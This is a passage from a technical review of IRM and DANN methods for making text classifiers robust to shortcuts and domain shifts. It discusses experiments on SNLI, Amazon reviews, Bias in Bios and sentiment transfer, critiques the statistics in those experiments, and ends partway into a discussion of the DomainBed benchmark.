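On misaligned pairs, IRM gained 2.5 points for the hypothesis shortcut and 1.5 for overlap, but the standard deviations across random seeds were 2.3 and 3.9 points. It also lost 1.5 to 1.8 points on unbiased pairs, where there was no shortcut to remove. Part of the remaining error on misaligned pairs is probably unrelated to the shortcut. In SNLI, two of the five annotators disagreed with the majority label on 31% of misaligned pairs, compared with 11% of aligned ones.

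The overlap result combines two opposite effects. IRM raised accuracy on entailed pairs with little overlap from 49.0% to 59.7% (with a standard deviation of 15.8 points), but lowered it on non-entailed pairs with high overlap from 80.7% to 77.8%. Even with domains built around the overlap shortcut, IRM did not help on HANS, a standard test set for that shortcut. HANS contains pairs with high overlap in three categories. On the non-entailed pairs, ERM was right at most 5.8% of the time in any category, and IRM at most 1.8%.

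### Strength, prevalence and data size

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data one at a time: the shortcut's strength (how often it agrees with the label where it occurs), its prevalence (the share of examples in which it occurs), and the number of training examples.

As the shortcut grew stronger, ERM's accuracy on misaligned pairs fell. IRM's accuracy stayed roughly constant for the planted tokens and fell more slowly than ERM's for the natural shortcuts. When the researchers varied the prevalence of the tokens from 10% to 100%, IRM overtook ERM only at high prevalence. Data size mattered most for the natural shortcuts, where ERM was better on small training sets. For the overlap shortcut, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set, which had about 150,000 pairs.

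Prevalence matters partly because the IRMv1 penalty squares a derivative averaged over all the examples in a domain. If the shortcut occurs in a tenth of the texts and the model's confidence is right on the others, the derivative is a tenth as large and its square is a hundredth as large. The reduction in loss from using the shortcut shrinks only to a tenth, so the penalty weight λ must be ten times as large to outweigh it. In the two-domain example, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the cue alone than for the ERM solution once λ exceeds about 62. If only a tenth of the texts contained the token, this threshold would be about 620. A larger λ also magnifies the effect of sampling noise on the genuine features.

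Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy, as happened in the independent reproduction of the Colored MNIST result. A collapsed model also fails on its own training data, so a developer could discard it without target-domain data. Dranker and colleagues kept these runs in their results. Most of the other IRM runs beat ERM when the natural shortcut was strong or common.

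### Where the link between shortcut and label comes from

Dranker and colleagues chose each planted token according to the label, but a shortcut can become linked to a label in other ways. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, analyse an attribute Z that affects the text but should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers find it helpful. Later work on IRM uses their causal terms to distinguish three origins of a shortcut:

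- **Label-generated:** the label itself produces the attribute, as when a website adds a banner to the reviews that it has marked as helpful.
- **Confounding:** a common cause affects both. Books may receive more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books may be readier to mark a review as helpful. Positive reviews then appear more helpful.
- **Selection:** the link arises from which examples enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror films in it will have unusually high ratings.

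The direction of causation between text and label also matters. Readers judge a review's helpfulness from its text, so the text causes the helpfulness label, whereas a reviewer's star rating (or the opinion behind it) causes the text.

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if changing Z, with everything else fixed, never changes its prediction. Nobody can check this on ordinary data, because each text exists with only one value of Z. But they prove that an invariant classifier must satisfy a condition that can be measured.

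| Direction | Link between Z and the label | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | f(X) is independent of Z within each class |
| Text causes label | Confounding | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| Text causes label | Selection | f(X) is independent of Z within each class |

The last row also assumes that the parts of the text affected by Z add nothing to the prediction once Z and the rest of the text are known.

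The conditions differ because the unaffected part of the text relates to Z differently in each case. If the label causes the text, this part reflects the label, which correlates with Z, so requiring overall independence would remove real information about the label. If the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z, the unaffected part is independent of Z overall but not within a class. For example, a badly written review marked as helpful probably got its votes from generous readers. Since generous readers tend to be book buyers, and books get positive reviews, bad writing and positive sentiment are correlated within the "helpful" class.

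To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. The label was helpfulness in one task and, in the other, whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is a cause of the text. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. On the clothing task, the wrong penalty, which required independence overall, made the model's predictions more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the within-class penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with negation as the shortcut, but the overall penalty did not.

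These penalties need the value of Z for every text, while IRM needs only domain labels. Wang and Veitch derived the corresponding conditions for domains. IRM's condition is right when the stable features cause the label and the domains differ in how common those features are. When the label causes the text, IRM is generally suitable only if class frequencies are the same in every domain.

Wang and Veitch demonstrated this with a genuine cue that is right 75% of the time and a shortcut that is right 80% to 95% of the time in four training domains but only 10% in the test domain. The share of positive examples ranged from 10% to 90% across the training domains. When the label generated both features, IRMv1 kept the shortcut, and the outputs they report imply an accuracy of only 42.5% in the test domain. Reweighting the examples so that the classes were equally common restored the best possible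 accuracy of 75%. When the cue caused the label, plain IRMv1 worked, but the same reweighting made the cue's apparent reliability vary between domains, and the model learned to output zero for every input. Many researchers balance classes routinely, but doing so can help or harm IRM depending on the causal direction between the cue and the label.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every way a shortcut can arise. In their experiment on photographs of toys, the shortcut was in the lighting and was generated from the label. ERM reached 65.5% accuracy and IRM 66.7%. Requiring independence from the lighting overall gave 72.7%, and requiring it within each class and domain, as their theory recommends, gave 85.4%.

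### Nine combinations of dataset and shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on all three origins with three text datasets. These were 100,000 Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 AG News articles on four topics, and 87,533 IMDB descriptions of thriller or romance films. The text causes the label in the first two datasets, while the label causes the text in the third.

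The encoder was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and Grunenwald and colleagues kept it frozen. It converted each text to a vector of 768 numbers, and training adjusted only a linear layer on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had exactly the same features and the same trainable weights. There were two training domains, and the test data inverted the shortcut. The researchers created the shortcuts as follows:

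- For the label-generated shortcut, they flipped 20% of the training labels at random and then inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, and never in the test data.
- For confounding, a hidden variable changed some of the training labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one domain, 10% in the other and always in the test data.
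- For selection, they inserted nothing and chose which texts to keep. For example, long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one domain and 90% of the other, and the test data contained only short romances and long thrillers.

| Accuracy with the shortcut inverted (ERM → IRM) | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
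| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was more accurate than ERM on shifted data in all nine settings, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points. On data that resembled the training set, it was less accurate in all nine, by between 2.2 and 11.7 points. The gains on shifted data vary mainly because ERM's accuracy there ranges from 12% to 76%, while IRM's stays between 64% and 84%.

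The gain was smallest for confounding on IMDB, probably because the shortcut was weaker. Grunenwald and colleagues set the hidden variable to override the true label less often there. Their description of the procedure implies that the inserted word agreed with the training label in about 87% and 80% of film descriptions in the two domains, compared with 94% and 86% of book reviews.

They conclude from these results that the origin of a shortcut matters less than whether its link to the label varies across the training domains. This is compatible with the theorem of Kaur and colleagues, because the nine settings did not include the cases in which IRM's condition is wrong. The classes were balanced in every domain, and the genuine link between text and label never changed.

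Confounding can also vary in ways that are harder for IRM to handle. Grunenwald and colleagues changed only how reliably the inserted word indicated the hidden variable. They acknowledge that if the hidden variable's effect on the label differed between domains, IRM would have no stable relationship to find. If only the hidden variable's frequency differed, IRM would work only if the text contained enough information about the label that did not depend on that variable. *When Shift Happens* (2025) proves that under shifts in hidden confounding, effective generalisation requires relationships specific to each domain, which IRM is designed to discard.

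### Label noise and the choice of penalty weight

The comparison between ERM and IRM depended heavily on the random label flips. The flips limit how well the genuine features can predict the training labels, but they don't make the inserted word less reliable, because it is inserted according to the flipped label. On AG News with the label-generated shortcut, ERM's accuracy on the inverted test data was 80.7% without label noise, higher than IRM's 73.3%. With 25% label noise, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. On the other two datasets, IRM was ahead even without noise, by 17 and 26 points, but noise widened the gap to more than 60 points.

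PunctuatedSST-2, an earlier dataset, shows a similar dependence on label noise. It consists of film-review sentences whose punctuation, an exclamation mark or a full stop, agrees with the sentiment label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 came close to the best possible accuracy when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but did much worse than the paper's proposed variant when there was no label noise. Clean labels also partly explain Dranker and colleagues' modest gains on SNLI, where the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the token did.

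Grunenwald and colleagues kept the shortcut's average reliability fixed and varied how much its reliability differed between the two domains. They found that IRM could also succeed when the difference was small, although larger differences gave higher accuracy.

They chose λ = 100 by comparing four values on data with the inverted shortcut. A developer facing an unknown shift would not have such data. The other values usually gave similar results, but for selection on AG News with 20% label noise, accuracy was 79.7% at λ = 100 and 61.2% at λ = 125.

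The same comparison contradicts the main result for confounding. In all twelve combinations of dataset and noise level, ERM was more accurate than IRM at every weight. On AG News with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0% at λ = 100. The paper's text, however, states that IRM consistently outperformed ERM. ERM's accuracy in these runs was 74% to 88%, far above the 24% to 62% in the main experiment, so the shortcut must have reduced its accuracy much less. The evidence for IRM is therefore weaker for confounding than for the other two origins.

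### Gender in biographies and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues next tested less artificial shortcuts, using Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. The classifier did not receive the gender but could infer it from names and pronouns. Each task paired a profession that was mostly male in the dataset with one that was mostly female, such as physician and nurse. The researchers resampled the texts so that 99% of the people in one training domain, 80% in the other and none in the test data had their profession's usual gender. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels and raised λ to 1,000.

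Across ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger when DistilBERT represented the two professions similarly (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than when it represented them very differently (from 58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because gender is a more useful cue when the professions are hard to tell apart. But IRM still scored below chance on attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, where it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation of 13.2.

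The link between gender and profession occurs naturally, but its strengths and its complete reversal are artificial. In a supplementary six-profession task with one random seed, ERM still scored 70.6% after the reversal, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed the gender cue.

The other dataset, ActorCorr, comes from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025). It contains film reviews for sentiment classification, with actors' names planted in them. In 5% of the reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one domain and 85% of the time in the other. They tested each review in its original form, with the matching name, and with the misleading name.

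| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

At λ = 10, IRM's pooled accuracy was 74.5%, but the gain of 0.6 points over ERM is within the variation between seeds. Pooled accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, since a model that relies on names gains accuracy on the reviews with matching names. At λ = 100, IRM was almost ten points better than ERM when the name was misleading and about four points worse on the original reviews. An actor's name, unlike the word "moon" in a book review, may carry real information about a film, which may partly explain the lower accuracy on the original reviews.

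Averaging over the two classes also made the model look less sensitive to names than it was. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on average, which combines a loss of 14.8 points on negative reviews that mentioned Morgan Freeman with a gain of 5.1 points on positive reviews that mentioned Adam Sandler. The penalty had reversed the name's effect on positive reviews instead of removing it. On negative reviews, the loss was at least 12 points at every penalty weight.

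### Methods that use the shortcut directly

IRM does not require knowing which word is the shortcut or which texts contain it, but in both studies the researchers used that knowledge to build the domains. Someone who has it could remove the correlation directly. Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM only with ERM, so they did not test that alternative.

The simplest alternative is to balance the data. In the Amazon experiment with the label-generated shortcut, the inserted word disagreed with the label in 30% of one domain and 10% of the other, or about 16,000 of the 80,000 training reviews. Combining these with 16,000 reviews in which the word agreed would give a training set of 32,000 in which the word carried no information about the label. In the clinical and hate-speech tasks of Tan, Sheng and colleagues, such balancing clearly beat ERM.

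*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies the same idea to networks already trained by ERM, fitting a new final layer on data with groups of equal size. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) uses a version of this method with BERT on CivilComments and MNLI. Last-layer retraining would have been a close comparison for Grunenwald and colleagues, since they trained only a final layer.

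For gender, researchers can also edit the frozen representation. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute. On Bias in Bios with frozen BERT representations, it reduced the average gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) found a smaller effect with the same method, which reduced the gap from 14.2 to 12.1 percentage points across all 28 professions. Neither study reversed the link between gender and profession in its test data, so we cannot tell from their results whether erasure would match IRM's 78.78%.

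IRM would have a real advantage if domains exposed a shortcut without having been designed to do so. Experiments with planted shortcuts cannot show how often this happens.

### The frozen encoder

The IRMv1 penalty loses its influence when a network fits every training example, but a linear layer with 768 weights cannot memorise 80,000 noisy labels. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder to isolate the effect of the training objective and leave full fine-tuning for future work.

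Dranker and colleagues did fine-tune BERT, and they gained 4.3 points with a planted token, compared with 38 to 58 points for Grunenwald and colleagues' label-generated shortcuts. Fine-tuning the encoder is only one possible reason for the smaller gain. The SNLI experiment also added no label noise, and its genuine features were more reliable than the token. An experiment that fine-tuned the encoder on noisy labels, with a shortcut stronger than the genuine features, would separate these explanations.

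## Sentiment classification across kinds of review: small gains, and sometimes harm

Sentiment classification tests these methods on naturally occurring shifts. Researchers train a classifier to tell positive from negative texts in some domains, such as film and hotel reviews, and test it on another, such as tweets. Most of the datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so the limit that unequal class rates place on DANN rarely applies. But nobody knows in advance which shortcuts the classifier will learn, or whether their reliability varies between the training domains. In most comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained encoder, DANN changes accuracy by less than a point, and in one it lowers accuracy by more than two points.

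### Three training domains and a fourth held out

In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on IMDb film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews and Sentiment140 tweets. Each domain supplied 10,000 training texts. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and repeated every run with eight random seeds.

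They compared DANN, IRM, group DRO and Fish, a method that looks for updates on which the gradients of the different domains agree. They also tested their own method, attribution-guided masking (AGM), which identifies the quarter of the tokens in each text that most influence the loss and penalises the model for relying on them. Their main measure was the gap between F1 on the training domains and F1 on the held-out domain. For the three kinds of review the gaps were small, at most 0.034. Tweets were much harder:

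| Tweets held out | F1 on training domains | F1 on tweets (standard deviation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.952 | 0.688 (0.036) | 0.264 |
| IRM | 0.944 | 0.706 (0.034) | 0.238 |
| Group DRO | 0.951 | 0.703 (0.029) | 0.248 |
| Fish | 0.954 | 0.707 (0.021) | 0.247 |
| AGM | 0.950 | 0.706 (0.015) | 0.244 |

IRM has the smallest gap, but the experiment cannot separate it from the others. Its 95% confidence interval (0.218 to 0.266) contains all of AGM's (0.235 to 0.256) and DANN's mean. IRM's gap also varied the most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Harkare and colleagues first tried a penalty weight of 10,000 after 100 warm-up steps, which failed entirely. The results in the table come from a weight of 100 after 500 warm-up steps.

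The gap is also a poor measure of robustness because it shrinks when a model does worse on its own training domains. IRM's gap is 0.009 smaller than Fish's only because its F1 on the training domains is lower; their F1 scores on tweets are within 0.001 of each other. Because the gap is an absolute difference, it can also be large when a model does better on the new domain than on its training domains. With product reviews held out, IRM had the largest gap of the five methods (0.034), but its F1 was 0.936 on the product reviews and 0.902 on the training domains, which included the difficult tweets.

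Harkare and colleagues also report gaps for plain BERT and RoBERTa, which are 0.240 and 0.271 on tweets. Each figure is an average over three models, each trained on a single source domain, whereas every other method used all three sources together. This difference in training matters most for film reviews, where the gap is 0.100 for plain RoBERTa and 0.018 for DANN. Most of the 0.100 comes from the model trained only on hotel reviews, whose F1 drops by 0.218. The model trained only on product reviews loses 0.045. ERM on the three pooled domains would probably also avoid most of this loss, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes that baseline, so the comparison cannot show that DANN, IRM or any other method caused an improvement.

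The single-source scores in the appendix suggest that any improvement was small. RoBERTa trained on product reviews alone reached an F1 of 0.710 on tweets and 0.909 on film reviews, both slightly above all five methods. BERT trained on the same reviews reached 0.720 on tweets. With product or hotel reviews held out, the best of the five methods beat the best single-source RoBERTa by less than 0.01. This comparison favours the single-source models, because picking the best source requires target labels, but a large benefit from the special training objectives still seems unlikely.

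Harkare and colleagues attribute DANN's result on tweets to the domain classifier, which they argue could recognise tweets from superficial features such as length and informal spelling. But when tweets were the held-out domain, the domain classifier received none and learned only to tell film, product and hotel reviews apart. A simpler explanation is that training an encoder to hide the differences between three kinds of review does not train it to ignore the differences between reviews and tweets.

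### DANN on fine-tuned encoders

An earlier study, *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wright and Augenstein, 2020), includes the baseline missing here. Wright and Augenstein trained on reviews of three types of Amazon product and tested on a fourth. They also trained on tweets about four news events, labelled as rumours or not, and tested on a fifth event. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and BERT on the pooled training domains, with and without DANN. For DANN, they attached the domain classifier to either an early layer or the last one.

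| | Without DANN | DANN at an early layer | DANN at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT (accuracy) | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Reviews, BERT (accuracy) | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Rumours, DistilBERT (F1) | 62.3% | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Rumours, BERT (F1) | 63.3% | 62.8% | 62.5% |

DANN improved one of the eight results, by 0.1 points. It had an advantage over the baseline because it also trained on the unlabelled target texts, including those in the test set. However, its adversarial loss had a weight of only 0.003, a value Wright and Augenstein took from earlier work, so a higher weight might have had a larger effect in either direction. Averaging the predictions of separate models for each domain helped more than DANN, raising DistilBERT's accuracy on reviews to 90.0%.

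Wright and Augenstein suggest that pretrained transformers are already fairly robust to changes of domain. They trained one classifier per product type and compared the classifiers' predictions on new reviews. The DistilBERT classifiers agreed with one another much more than small convolutional networks did. If models trained on different products already make nearly the same predictions, removing product-specific features can change little. This is consistent with the half-point gain from DANN that Tan, He and colleagues found with RoBERTa-large on similar reviews.

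DANN did more damage in an experiment by Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*. They used the same four product types as the original DANN experiment on Amazon reviews, again as twelve pairs of source and target, but replaced the small network with BERT. They tested four procedures with five runs each:

| Training procedure | Mean target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labelled source reviews | 89.93% |
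| Further pretraining on target reviews, then fine-tuning | 90.78% |
| Further pretraining, then fine-tuning with DANN | 87.68% |
| Further pretraining, then fine-tuning while still predicting masked target words | 91.74% |

In further pretraining, BERT continues its original task of predicting masked words, now on unlabelled target reviews. This raised accuracy by 0.85 points, and continuing the task during fine-tuning added almost another point. DANN started from the same further-pretrained model but was less accurate than plain fine-tuning on all twelve pairs, and its results varied more than twice as much between runs. Karouzos and colleagues tried several weights and schedules for the adversarial loss and reported the best results.

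Part of this damage may come from how Karouzos and colleagues set up the adversarial loss. Their formula minimises the label loss minus the domain loss over the model's parameters, without specifying that the domain classifier should maximise it. If the domain classifier also minimises this expression, it can lower it by swapping its two outputs, an error that training with a gradient reversal layer would soon correct. They saw this swapping in their experiments and could prevent it only by extensive tuning. They also quote an average of 90.12% for an earlier adversarial version of BERT, so a loss of two points is not inevitable.

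They also measured how easily a separate classifier could tell source from target representations after each procedure. DANN made the domains hard to separate, as intended, but further pretraining did so to a similar degree without an adversarial loss. The most accurate procedure hardly reduced the separation compared with plain fine-tuning. Across the four procedures, target accuracy followed source accuracy more closely than it followed the distance between the domains. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, DANN lowered the divergence but raised the source error.

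Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024), in *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, report an even worse score for DANN with T5, a model that generates its answer as text. They trained on clothing reviews and tested on film reviews. DANN reached 52.3%, close to chance, compared with 83.3% for further pretraining on both domains and 80.9% for a method that directly matches the covariances of the two domains' features. DANN's score indicates that training failed, so it is stronger evidence of DANN's instability than of whether domain-invariant features are useful.

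The clearest recent gain comes from a different kind of test, reported in *RoIt-XMASA* (Avram, Antonie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 36,000 Italian and Romanian reviews of books, films and music, and trained multilingual encoders to predict which of four possible star ratings each review had. Adding adversarial losses for product type and language raised the F1 of XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, from 61.59% to 66.23%. Two other encoders gained 2.8 and 3.7 points. An automatic procedure adjusted the weights of the adversarial losses to lower the loss on validation data.

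All six combinations of language and product type appeared in the training, validation and test data, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new domain. The adversarial losses may have helped the model share what it learned between languages and products, or they may only have acted as regularisation. Avram and colleagues also reversed the sign of the domain losses instead of using a gradient reversal layer, which raises the same question about swapped outputs. They ran each model with only one seed. The test set has equal numbers of Italian and Romanian reviews, so XLM-R's overall accuracy should be the average of its accuracy on the two, 67.9%, but they report 68.9%.

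### Frozen encoders with a small trained network

When the pretrained encoder is frozen, DANN can change only the small network trained on top of it. *Feature Adaptation of Pre-Trained Language Models across Languages and Domains* tested this arrangement in 2020 with XLM-R and reviews of books, electronics, beauty products and music, labelled positive, negative or neutral. *Feature Adaptation of Pre-Trained Language Models across Languages and Domains* (2020) reports the average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains, with five runs for each:

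| Added to the frozen encoder | Mean target accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.12% |
| DANN | 68.06% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 70.05% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. It compares the average features of the source and target texts after a mapping that lets the comparison also capture differences in the distributions' shapes. Minimising MMD has the same goal as DANN but does not require training a second classifier. DANN improved results on eight of the twelve pairs and worsened them on the other four, and almost half of its total gain came from one pair, music to beauty products.

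In another test, the encoder was trained on English reviews and then classified German, French and Japanese ones. DANN changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.5 points when only the language changed, and raised it by 0.9 to 1.6 points when the product type changed too. Alignment (matching the overall distribution of features between domains) therefore helped more when the shift was larger.

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* whether the benefit also depends on the encoder. They froze three sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and two smaller encoders, RoBERTa-base and FinBERT (a version of BERT for financial text). They then trained a small network on top to classify sentiment, using about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews. The targets were sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and financial news (Financial PhraseBank). They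 compared DANN, MMD and the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues, which they applied only to labelled source reviews, without deliberately selecting pairs from different domains.

On SST-2, none of the losses made much difference. All conditions lie within 0.006 of each other in macro-F1 for the smallest and largest Qwen models. The spread is 0.020 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.028 for FinBERT, and in both cases the plain network scored highest. Tran and colleagues write that the conditions lie within 0.006 of each other for every encoder, which doesn't match their own results.

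The results on financial news differ much more:

| Macro-F1 on financial news | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

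For the smallest Qwen model, every loss improved the score, and DANN with MMD more than doubled it. For FinBERT, DANN lowered the score by 0.106 and the contrastive loss raised it by 0.076. Tran and colleagues argue that DANN pushes the small network to discard whatever distinguishes financial news from reviews, including features that FinBERT provides for judging financial sentiment. They argue that the contrastive loss does not push the network to remove those features, because it only separates positive from negative texts.

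These scores come from a test set of only 93 sentences. FinBERT's drop with DANN corresponds to about ten sentences, and its gain with the contrastive loss to about seven. On a test set this size, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about six points, before counting variation from training. Tran and colleagues used three seeds for the largest encoder and one for each of the others. The largest encoder's scores had standard deviations of up to 0.118, which is larger than either change in FinBERT's score.

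The low scores are also hard to interpret. Since 61% of the test sentences are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" has a macro-F1 of 0.38, one that always answers "negative" has 0.28, and tossing a coin gives about 0.49. The smallest Qwen model's rise from 0.309 to 0.389 with DANN could therefore come almost entirely from switching from mostly negative to mostly positive answers. All six scores for the largest model are lower than a coin toss would give.

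That model can do the task. In the paper's main experiment, which used all three losses, it reached 0.944 on the same sentences, compared with 0.428 in the table. The main experiment adapted the small network first to SST-2 and then to financial news, while the experiment in the table trained it from scratch for financial news alone. This change moved the score by more than 0.5, more than any loss did on any encoder. It suggests that training from scratch often went wrong, in which case the table's scores partly reflect which runs happened to recover.

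DANN and MMD also used the test sentences, without their labels, as their sample of the target domain. This is common in domain adaptation, and the experiments on frozen XLM-R did the same with reviews. But the scores therefore measure adaptation to these 93 sentences, and accuracy on other financial news could be lower.

### Pretraining coverage as an explanation

From these results, Tran and colleagues propose a preliminary rule that alignment helps when the encoder's pretraining has not covered the target domain, and otherwise does nothing or causes harm. When pretraining has covered the domain, they recommend the contrastive loss instead. The rule would explain why DANN rarely helps modern encoders on product reviews, since general pretraining includes plenty of similar text.

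The largest Qwen model does not fit the rule that alignment helps when coverage is poor. If its low baseline of 0.421 reflects poor coverage of financial news, the rule predicts a gain, but DANN raised the score by only 0.007 and MMD lowered it by 0.090. If its 0.944 in the main experiment reflects good coverage, the low baseline must have another cause, and the same could be true of the smallest model's 0.309. Tran and colleagues infer coverage largely from the score without adaptation, which makes the rule difficult to test. Baselines that are unusually low or high by chance will also tend to move back toward the average when anything changes, so noise alone can produce part of the pattern.

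FinBERT's high baseline may come from training on labels in the target domain rather than from pretraining on financial text. Tran and colleagues cite Araci's *FinBERT* (2019) for the encoder but don't specify which trained weights they used. According to *Enhancing TinyBERT for Financial Sentiment Analysis Using GPT-Augmented FinBERT Distillation* (2024), Araci continued pretraining the model on Reuters news, then fine-tuned it on labelled sentences from Financial PhraseBank, the dataset that supplied the 93 test sentences. If Tran and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights, the encoder had already learned from target-domain labels, possibly including those of the test sentences. DANN would then be damaging features fitted to those labels rather than general knowledge of financial language.

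Differences in class rates could also explain the harm. About 49% of the source reviews are positive, compared with 51% of the SST-2 sentences and 61% of the financial ones. By the limit for unequal class rates, exact matching would make the source and target error rates add up to at least 12 percentage points for financial news but only about 2 for SST-2. So we would expect more harm on financial news whatever the encoder was trained on. But class rates cannot fully explain the harm, because MMD also matches the overall distributions and it slightly raised FinBERT's score.

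Experiments with further pretraining test the effect of coverage more directly, because they add coverage deliberately. Uppaal and colleagues further pretrained T5 on different sets of unlabelled reviews, then trained it to classify sentiment in clothing reviews and tested it on film reviews. Its accuracy was 76.5% after further pretraining on clothing reviews only, 82.3% on film reviews only and 83.3% on both. T5's original pretraining very likely included text about films, yet more of it still helped, so coverage is a matter of degree.

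Karouzos and colleagues' results agree with the part of the rule that predicts harm, since DANN lowered accuracy by 3.1 points once BERT had trained on the target reviews. But they did not run DANN on the original BERT, so it is unclear whether that extra training made DANN harmful or whether DANN would have lowered accuracy as much without it.

Results for larger models seem to support the rule but also have a flaw. Uppaal and colleagues compared further pretraining with an MMD-based method on the same pair of domains at different model sizes. The MMD method's score fell from 78.6% with the base version of T5 to 65.2% with a 3-billion-parameter version, and to 51.8% with T0, a model of the same size that had also trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. The score for further pretraining rose from 83.3% to 92.0% and 93.8%. Larger models presumably cover more text, so the rule predicts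 a growing penalty for alignment. However, they trained both large models with a batch size of 1. An MMD computed from one source text and one target text only measures how far apart those two texts are, and minimising it pulls them together even if one is positive and the other negative. The decline may therefore come from the batch size.

Across all 40 pairs of domains that Uppaal and colleagues tested with the base model, the two approaches were closer. On Amazon reviews, further pretraining averaged 89.3% and the MMD method 89.0%, not a significant difference. On MNLI, which has sentence pairs from genres such as fiction and government reports, further pretraining led by 74.1% to 70.2%. It was also more stable. For the transfer from fiction to government reports, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs, compared with 23.4 for the MMD method. Both approaches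 need unlabelled target text, so neither can be used when the target domain is unknown during training.

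## Benchmarks of naturally occurring shifts: comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

The sentiment experiments differ in how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method, and the comparison by Harkare and colleagues has no ERM baseline trained on the same data. Benchmarks fix the datasets, the tuning procedure and the measure of success in advance, so researchers can compare every method with ERM on similar terms. Under these conditions, most of the reported advantages of DANN and IRM disappear. IRM's one large gain on a text benchmark came from how the researchers sampled the training data.

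### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of tuning attempts. Suppose a method is no better than ERM and its scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 settings then scores about 1.9 points above the average setting. If researchers compare that best score with a single run of ERM, the method looks almost two points better.

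The rule for choosing settings must also work without labels from the target domain, because a developer will not have them. Results vary with the random seed, so researchers need to repeat each run several times.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built these controls into DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. For each of nine methods and each held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings, then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. One of their rules selects the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Another uses labelled data from the test domain, and they include this rule only to show what ideal tuning could achieve.

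| Mean accuracy on the held-out domain | ERM | IRM | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% |
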